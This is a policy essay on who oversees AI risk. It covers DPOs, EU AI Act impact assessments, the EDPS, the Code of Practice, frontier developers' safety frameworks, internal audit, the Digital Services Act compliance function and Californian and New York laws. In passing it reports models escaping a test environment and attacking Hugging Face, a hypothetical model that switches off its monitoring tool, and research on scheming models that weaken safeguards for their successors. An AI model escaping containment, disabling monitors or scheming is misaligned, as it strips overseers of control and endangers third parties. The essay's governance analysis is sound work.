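Fewer organisations need a fundamental rights impact assessment than the comparison with DPIAs suggests. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Even for them, it covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, not systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

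This can look strange, because a public hospital that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out the assessment, while a private engineering firm that uses the same tool need not. The hospital also doesn't need one for its tumour detector if the detector is high-risk only because it is a medical device, although a missed tumour can do far more harm than a badly ranked application. It does need one for an AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, because that use is on the Act's list.

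For that triage system, the hospital would have to describe:

- where in the admission process staff use it;
- for how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, such as children or patients who do not speak the local language;
- the specific harms they could suffer, such as a long wait for someone having a stroke;
- how people oversee it, for example whether a nurse can overrule the ranking;
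- what the hospital will do if things go wrong, including who is in charge and how patients can complain.

It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

A DPIA for the same system would already cover the affected patients and much of the harm. The hospital can build on that work, so someone who knows the DPIA can save it a lot of repetition. This overlap supports Rámiš and Nonnemann's position better than Article 27(5), which they cite mistakenly, since it gives the DPO no role. Most systems that need the rights assessment are used to judge individuals, so the DPO will usually see them anyway.

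A DPO can ask why the hospital tested the triage system only on adults, but needs an emergency physician to judge how long a child with a high fever can safely wait.

### The EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a test of combining data protection with AI oversight, because the AI Act also made it the AI regulator for the EU's institutions. Its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) describes this new role as market surveillance authority. The EDPS also certifies certain high-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification, before institutions may use them.

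The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) kept the two jobs in one organisation but gave them to different teams. Parisini (2025), in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs*, reports that a new AI unit received seven posts in the 2025 budget and three staff from elsewhere in the organisation. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament that the unit was "organisationally independent" of the data protection side. The EDPS was also considering new internal rules on how the two sides should cooperate while staying independent. It separates the roles in its publications too. The National Law Review notes that it issued its November 2025 guidance on AI risks as data protection supervisor, not as AI regulator.

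The EDPS encourages a similar division inside the institutions through the AI Act correspondents it proposed, although the Act does not require them. According to Parisini, correspondents advise on the Act, help with risk management and fundamental rights impact assessments, and deal with the EDPS. Their duties should not affect the DPO's legal duties. An institution could still appoint its DPO as correspondent. Neither Parisini nor Wiewiórowski gives the correspondents' names or other jobs, so it is unclear how many institutions have combined the roles.

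The correspondents' network held its first full meeting in January 2025. DPOs have a separate network, which also discusses AI, according to Digital Watch's *EDPS and EU data protection officers focus on AI, cybersecurity and compliance*. If an institution has different people as correspondent and DPO, each hears about AI from the EDPS through a separate network.

The correspondents' main achievement so far has been helping the EDPS take an inventory, through a voluntary survey, of AI systems that may count as high-risk. The EDPS published the results in *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025). Most of the systems were used in policing, borders and justice, or in employment, according to Wiewiórowski, and this helped the EDPS decide where to supervise first. When the EDPS asked institutions to look for banned AI practices, none reported any.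 This is only mildly reassuring because the institutions were assessing themselves.

The network has not yet faced a hard case, such as a correspondent who wants to suspend a system that the institution's leadership relies on. The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, and correspondents lack the DPO's legal protection against dismissal. Still, the example shows that an organisation that knows both fields well separated the teams once it had about ten people for AI. It is weaker evidence for an agency or firm that can spare only one person for one day a week.

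### A 60-person firm

Suppose a private engineering firm with 60 employees buys an AI tool that ranks job applicants. The firm's quality manager spends 40 days a year, a fifth of the working year, as DPO. The head of human resources chose the tool and will use it, and therefore cannot oversee it.

If the tool needs a three-day first review and four half-day updates a year, as in the earlier hospital example, it takes five days of the DPO's time in the first year and two in each later year. The DPO can manage this if the firm adds five days to the post. The firm needs a DPIA but not a fundamental rights impact assessment. Nearly everything that could go wrong, such as unfair rankings, hidden use of sensitive data or applicants not knowing that software scored them, affects people whose data the firm holds. The DPO therefore has a legal right to be involved in almost all of these issues.

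The DPO still cannot test the tool properly, and neither can anyone else at the firm, because a company that hires eight people a year will never have enough results of its own to detect a moderate bias. But the firm can refuse to buy until the vendor shows how the tool performed with thousands of applicants for similar jobs, broken down by sex and age. The DPO can ask for this evidence and pay an outside statistician for a day to read it. The managing director then decides, in writing, whether to buy.

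Such a firm may not have a DPO. Article 37 of the GDPR probably does not require one, since hiring its own staff is not the firm's core activity. If it has none, it could appoint one voluntarily or hire an outside one, and include the AI work in the contract from the start.

### A hospital group with 40 systems

On the same assumptions, 40 systems would take 200 days in the first year, which is a full-time employee's working year. The first reviews would take 120 days and the updates 80. Some systems, such as software that controls the heating, will need less time, but a proper review of a clinical tool takes more than three days. Once the first reviews are done, the updates would still take two days a week.

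| | Engineering firm | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1 | 40 |
| Days of AI work in the first year | 5 | 200 |
| Worst likely harm | Applicants unfairly rejected | Patients injured or killed |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | Yes, for triage and recruitment, among others |
| Expertise needed | Hiring and some statistics | Radiology, emergency medicine, pharmacy and clinical statistics |
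| Can the DPO hold both roles? | Yes, with added time | No |

A full-time DPO who could spend half the year on AI could handle at most about 20 new systems that year. An officer with 40 days, half of them available for AI, could handle four. These numbers are rough, but an organisation can replace the assumptions with figures from its own timesheets to see how close it is to the limit.

The hospital group could give the DPO more staff. That would solve the shortage of time, but the DPO would then head a department that reads patients' records to check how AI tools perform, which is close to the arrangement at the Belgian bank that was fined. The DPO would also still lack the clinical knowledge to review the department's conclusions.

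The type of system can matter more than the number of systems. A fertility clinic with 60 employees and one AI tool that selects embryos has about as many systems as the engineering firm, but its DPO would need to understand a clinical trial to oversee the tool. The clinic should find an outside embryologist with no ties to the vendor, and have the DPO advise on the data. A call centre with 15 chatbots that run on the same model may be able to keep the roles together, because one thorough review covers most of what the chatbots have in common.

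At the hospital group, a separate AI governance officer with clinical training could lead the reviews and report to the board's quality committee. The DPO would advise on every system that uses personal data. To avoid the repetition that CEDPO feared, each department would fill in one form per system, and both officers would comment on it. The AI officer might want to keep the triage system's logs for three years, because dangerous mistakes are rare and take time to show up. The DPO might say one year is enough, since the logs record who came to the emergency department and why. The medical director would read both opinions, set the retention period and record the reason.

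## Who oversees model risk inside companies that build advanced AI

Frontier developers assign people to oversee model risk, but their published rules do not include the DPO among them. At OpenAI, a group of advisers reviews each major model and the chief executive decides whether to release it. An EU code of practice calls for more independent oversight, including an executive who monitors severe risks but does not run research or products, and auditors who report to the board. But no EU or US law creates an overseer of frontier models who is protected from instructions as a DPO is, and a company that creates a safety role can also change it.

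### Commitment 8

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models into practical commitments. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as a source of "systemic risk", such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. Under Commitment 8, reproduced in the unofficial online edition *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a developer has to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

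The Code names four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
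| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's measures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

Ownership, monitoring and assurance match the three lines of defence, with the board above them. A developer that follows the Code's suggestions is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, but it may choose another arrangement. The rules are lighter for small and medium-sized companies, although a small company can still train a dangerous model. One board member may do the overseeing, and the Code does not repeat the requirement that the monitoring executive stay out of research.

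The monitoring executive is the Code's closest equivalent to a DPO for AI, but the resemblance is loose. This person belongs to top management, where regulators say a DPO usually should not be, and carries out risk assessments as well as advising on them. The Code also does not forbid the chief executive from telling this person how to do the job.

The Code is more specific about resources than the GDPR, listing staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters because an overseer who doubts a test result may want to rerun the test, using chips that the researchers also want.

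The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include staff who can challenge decisions, assessors who are independent enough to be unbiased, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks with reasonable grounds to believe it is true. A developer need not show all of these. The retaliation example concerns reports to authorities, so it would not clearly protect an officer who had only sent an unwelcome memo to the chief executive.

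### Who has signed and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and is still not on the list. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it either. Commitment 8 affects well under 21 companies, because the safety chapter matters only to the few that supply the most advanced models.

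Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

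The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, but it would have to base any fine on the Act. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and does not mention a monitoring executive or an auditor. If a signatory let its head of research monitor the risks of that research, the Commission could object that the company had departed from the Code. To fine the company, it would probably also have to show that the company had assessed or handled the risks badly. Meta has to comply with Article 55 by means other than the Code, and could try to do so without filling any of the four roles.

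### OpenAI: advisers who cannot delay a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how a model gets from testing to release. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, a second report describes the safeguards, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.

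The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's safety committee can ask for information and review the decision, and the board may reverse it. The advisers can neither reverse the decision nor impose even a short pause, because OpenAI states that management can decide without them, so that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

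Management also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and management may reappoint them, so they face the same temptation to soften an opinion as a DPO on a short contract. But the arrangement puts knowledgeable people close to the decision, and OpenAI commits to recording the group's reasoning.

Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and OpenAI says it will investigate. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A data protection officer employed by OpenAI could therefore learn about a model's hacking ability by asking for this summary, without a special right under the GDPR.

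OpenAI covers legal duties in Europe and California in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). Under this document, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees their systemic risks. For the details of release decisions, the document refers to the 2025 framework, which leaves those decisions to the chief executive of the whole company. If the Irish company's directors believed that a release would break the AI Act, they would have a legal reason to keep the model off the EU market, but the document sets out no procedure for doing so.

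The document also does not name the executive who monitors risk or the person who gives the board assurance, the two roles in Commitment 8 that most resemble independent oversight. This is a public summary, so the version the AI Office receives may be more detailed.

Two reports in August 2026 suggest that these arrangements are not settled. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to the head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects.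 Whether this weakens oversight depends on whether the head of safety has the time and staff to assess the subjects together.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because a model had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had promised in the 2025 version to update the framework before any model got that far, so a rewrite was to be expected. It may strengthen the rules, but OpenAI writes the rules that are meant to restrain it, and it is revising them just as they begin to apply to its products.

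### Anthropic: a trust outside the management

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, left the final decision on a model's risks and safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, a senior employee, also received staff reports of possible breaches. In October 2024 the company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An officer with authority over research can put decisions into effect, but Commitment 8 calls for a monitoring executive who does not run research. A company that gave both jobs to one person would need someone else to do the monitoring.

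Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of all its deployed models and explains why it is going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company can use these reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. If that decision rests partly on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. GovAI presents this as a rule for special cases, so other releases presumably do not need their approval.

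The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer picked by management alone may hope to be hired again, and requiring the trust's approval reduces that problem. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly, and the trust depends on those briefings to know when a review is worth requesting.

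In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy that staff can use to report suspected breaches. The revised policy adds reporting channels, forbids retaliation and lets people ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The history of Anthropic's policy also shows how easily a company can change its own limits. The policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. The first version required tests at least every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished its latest tests three days late, which it considered a minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The reason may well be sound, since hurried tests can understate what a model can do. To its credit, Anthropic published all of this, but it broke a rule, judged how serious the breach was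 and then relaxed the rule without needing any outside body to agree.

### Google DeepMind and the missing privacy officer

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the third version of Google DeepMind's rules, which covers a wider range of risks and refines how the company assesses them. Google updated the page in April 2026. In the previous version, from February 2025, the company assigned internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, to approve its response to a dangerous capability. It did not say who sat on them or how they settled disagreements. A council can bring together more kinds of expertise than one officer, but it is harder for an outsider to find out who objected.

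None of these arrangements gives the DPO a stated role. OpenAI's European document mentions privacy only in connection with the company's security programme, which protects training data, customer data and model weights. The document also lists who may propose changes to it. The list includes the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the chief information security officer, but not the DPO.

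Anthropic's record of its policy includes one item related to a DPO's work, an April 2026 statement that the company had finished an internal study of how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. If such a change means keeping users' conversations longer, the company must involve its DPO.

### Internal audit

Commitment 8 does not specify how a developer should give its board assurance. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose using internal audit, a profession that dates from the 1930s and is now standard in banks and listed companies. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, draws up a plan of what to examine, the board approves it, and the results go directly to the board.

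Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels. At the hypothetical company whose new model broke into a simulated network in nine of ten runs and twice switched off a monitoring tool, auditors of the model would check whether those tests reflect what it can really do and whether its refusals hold up against determined users. Auditors of the surrounding systems would check who can copy the weights and whether anyone receives an alert when a monitor goes off. Auditors of governance would check whether the person who approved the release had the authority to do so and had seen the nine break-ins.

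Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a launch and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance audits rely on interviews and documents, so they cost less and their findings last longer. A DPO's experience would also be most useful in these audits. However, they can miss bad practice when a company's paperwork is in order. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed a known flaw in its software.

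Whether employees or an outside firm should do the audits depends partly on confidentiality. Employees can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company is judging itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in specialists for particular audits. Arrangements can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had taken most of it in-house by 2024.

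Mixed teams still have to decide what outsiders may see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but auditors who depend on a company's answers will find it harder to notice what the company has overlooked.

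Conflicts of interest can arise because the people best able to audit a safety test are often those who designed it. A developer that recruits auditors from its safety team needs a cooling-off period before those auditors examine their own former work, as banking supervisors recommend for banks.

The hardest problem is deciding how often to audit. Auditors in other industries usually review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an 11-month-old audit finding would describe how the company worked three releases ago. Quarterly audits would keep up, but each takes weeks and pulls engineers away from other work, including safety work. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore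 suggest annual audits for stable matters such as who may approve a release, more frequent audits for the fastest-changing risks, and rapid reviews after an incident. Software could check some controls continuously, such as whether every copy of a model's weights has a recorded owner.

In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance went beyond tests of particular models and security certificates to cover a company's own decision-making. Outside access has since grown. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for secure on-site work, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and publication. These assessments are close to an audit of models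 and systems. An audit of governance would also have to examine whether the chief executive gave proper weight to the advisers' recommendation.

### Models that never leave the company

Most of these checks come before a public release, but a company can use a model for months before then. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially for AI research. A company may even keep its best model to itself to stay ahead of competitors.

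The main danger they describe is a model that secretly pursues its own aims, which researchers call "scheming". If such a model writes the code that trains its successor, it may pass on its aims or weaken the safeguards before anyone outside the company has seen it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage outside the company before release, whether or not it is scheming.

Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, which would supervise decisions on internal use and enforce the company's safety rules through technical monitoring and human review. Separate rules would determine which employees may use a model and for what. The company would also write up a model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally, and share the write-up with selected staff and government agencies.

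At the hypothetical company, engineers could not have given long programming tasks to the model that switched off its monitor until the board had considered the case. An overseer concerned only with releases might not have heard of the problem until the model had been in use for weeks.

However, a board is slow, and engineers may find a new use for a model every day, so the board would have to set limits in advance and leave daily checks to the team. Because the proposal is addressed to companies, they can also appoint friendly members or decline to create the board. Stix and colleagues call the proposal a first prototype.

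Developers' own rules already cover some internal use of AI. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to important AI agents that only its employees use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. In some cases, its document for Europe and California also covers the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's controls.

### The compliance function in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 shows what a legal post with a wider remit than the DPO's could look like. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

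Article 41 requires each of these companies to have a compliance function independent of its operations, with enough authority, resources and access to the management body. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and can warn it about these risks. The company may not remove the head without the management body's prior approval, and must give the head's name to the regulators.

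The compliance officers have to ensure that the company identifies the risks, reports them properly and takes reasonable measures against them. They also organise the yearly independent audit. Suppose a video app recommends increasingly extreme dieting clips to teenagers. The app's DPO can question the use of data about what each teenager watched. The head of compliance can tell the board that the clips are making children ill, even if the company handles the data lawfully.

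Google and Meta run services that come under Article 41, and the duty concerns the risks of those services. Training a powerful model does not by itself bring a company under the article. A model that can attack computer networks would be relevant only if that risk arose from how a service works or how people use it.

There is little public evidence on whether the compliance function required by Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act works. Yearly audits must cover Article 41 and companies publish the reports, but an auditor can more easily confirm that a reporting line exists than that the board listens. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. X had been subject to Article 41 for more than two years. Its compliance function did not prevent the breaches, although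 its officers may have warned against them and been overruled.

Article 41 has a weakness even as written. The management body must approve any dismissal of the head of compliance, but it also receives that person's unwelcome warnings. If executives dominate the body, they can approve the dismissal themselves. DPOs at EU institutions have a stronger safeguard because an outside regulator must consent to their dismissal.

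### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most compute-intensive models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance practices and risks from the company's own use of its models. The law does not prescribe an officer, a reporting line or an audit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the law with the EU Code in one template, and the template's section on responsibility follows the Code's Commitment 8.

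The company may change its framework, but it has to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It also has to send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Still, a developer that has written an independent safety officer into its framework has to either follow the framework or change it publicly.

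SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

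If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the concerns to directors and officers at least every quarter.

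Californian law fills part of the gap in the GDPR's protection of DPOs. An officer in San Francisco who was dismissed after warning the chief executive that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a good claim, if assessing such risks was part of the job. A DPO with no safety duties would probably not qualify. An officer employed in Dublin might not either, because it is doubtful that Californian employment law would apply to that contract. The law protects reports but does not give anyone a general freedom from instructions.

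New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's more closely, and it is due to apply from January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act has no special protection for AI staff, so they would rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

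### Four designs, six tests

The table compares the DPO with the other designs for overseeing a frontier model. A company-appointed safety officer is one whose post exists only because the developer created it, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

| Test | DPO | Digital Services Act compliance head | Internal audit | Company-appointed safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Personal data | Risks from very large platforms and search engines | Whatever the board puts in the audit plan | Whatever the company's policy covers, usually catastrophic risks |
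| Resources | Guaranteed for data protection tasks only | The law requires enough | The board decides | Management decides, though the Code asks for enough |
| Independence | No instructions, and no dismissal for doing the DPO's tasks | Separate from operations; removal needs the management body's approval | Reports to the board | Depends on the policy and the contract |
| Freedom from conflicts | May not decide why or how to process personal data | May not run operations | Should not audit its own past work | Often takes part in the decisions |
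| Knowledge | Data protection law and practice | Platform rules and risks | Strong on controls, often weaker on models | Usually the strongest on models |
| Powers | Advises and can contact the data protection regulator | Warns the management body and deals with regulators | Reports to the board after examining the evidence | From advice to joint approval, as the company chooses |

The main weakness of data protection officers (DPOs) in this role is their limited remit. More training would help them interpret test results better, but it would not extend their legal guarantees to cover those results.

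Compared with a DPO, the compliance function under the Digital Services Act has a broader remit but weaker protection from dismissal. Its remit shows that a legislator can create an internal overseer for harms as varied as election interference and eating disorders. But the management body can approve the removal of the head of compliance, even when that body is the one seeking it. A version for AI developers would need independent directors or a regulator to approve a dismissal. It would also need to require knowledge of AI testing, because a lawyer who knows the rules on platforms, like most DPOs, could not judge a capability test.

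Internal audit usually comes too late. If a company publishes a model's weights in January and its auditors discover in March that the board never saw the results of a cyberattack test, the company can use the finding to improve its next release, but it can't take back the weights. A company could require a short audit before every release, but this would give the auditors a near-veto and the conflicts that come with it. Internal audit therefore works better alongside a second-line overseer than in place of one.

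The safety officer is often the best informed of the four and the closest to the decision, but has the least protection. The company wrote the job description, pays the salary and can abolish the post or move its work elsewhere. Commitment 8 of the Code puts some pressure on signatories to keep such a role and separate it from research, but a company can withdraw. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its own rules as long as it explains why. An officer's contract could guarantee a fixed term and a right to be heard, but the company could still give the release decision to someone who never asks for the officer's opinion.
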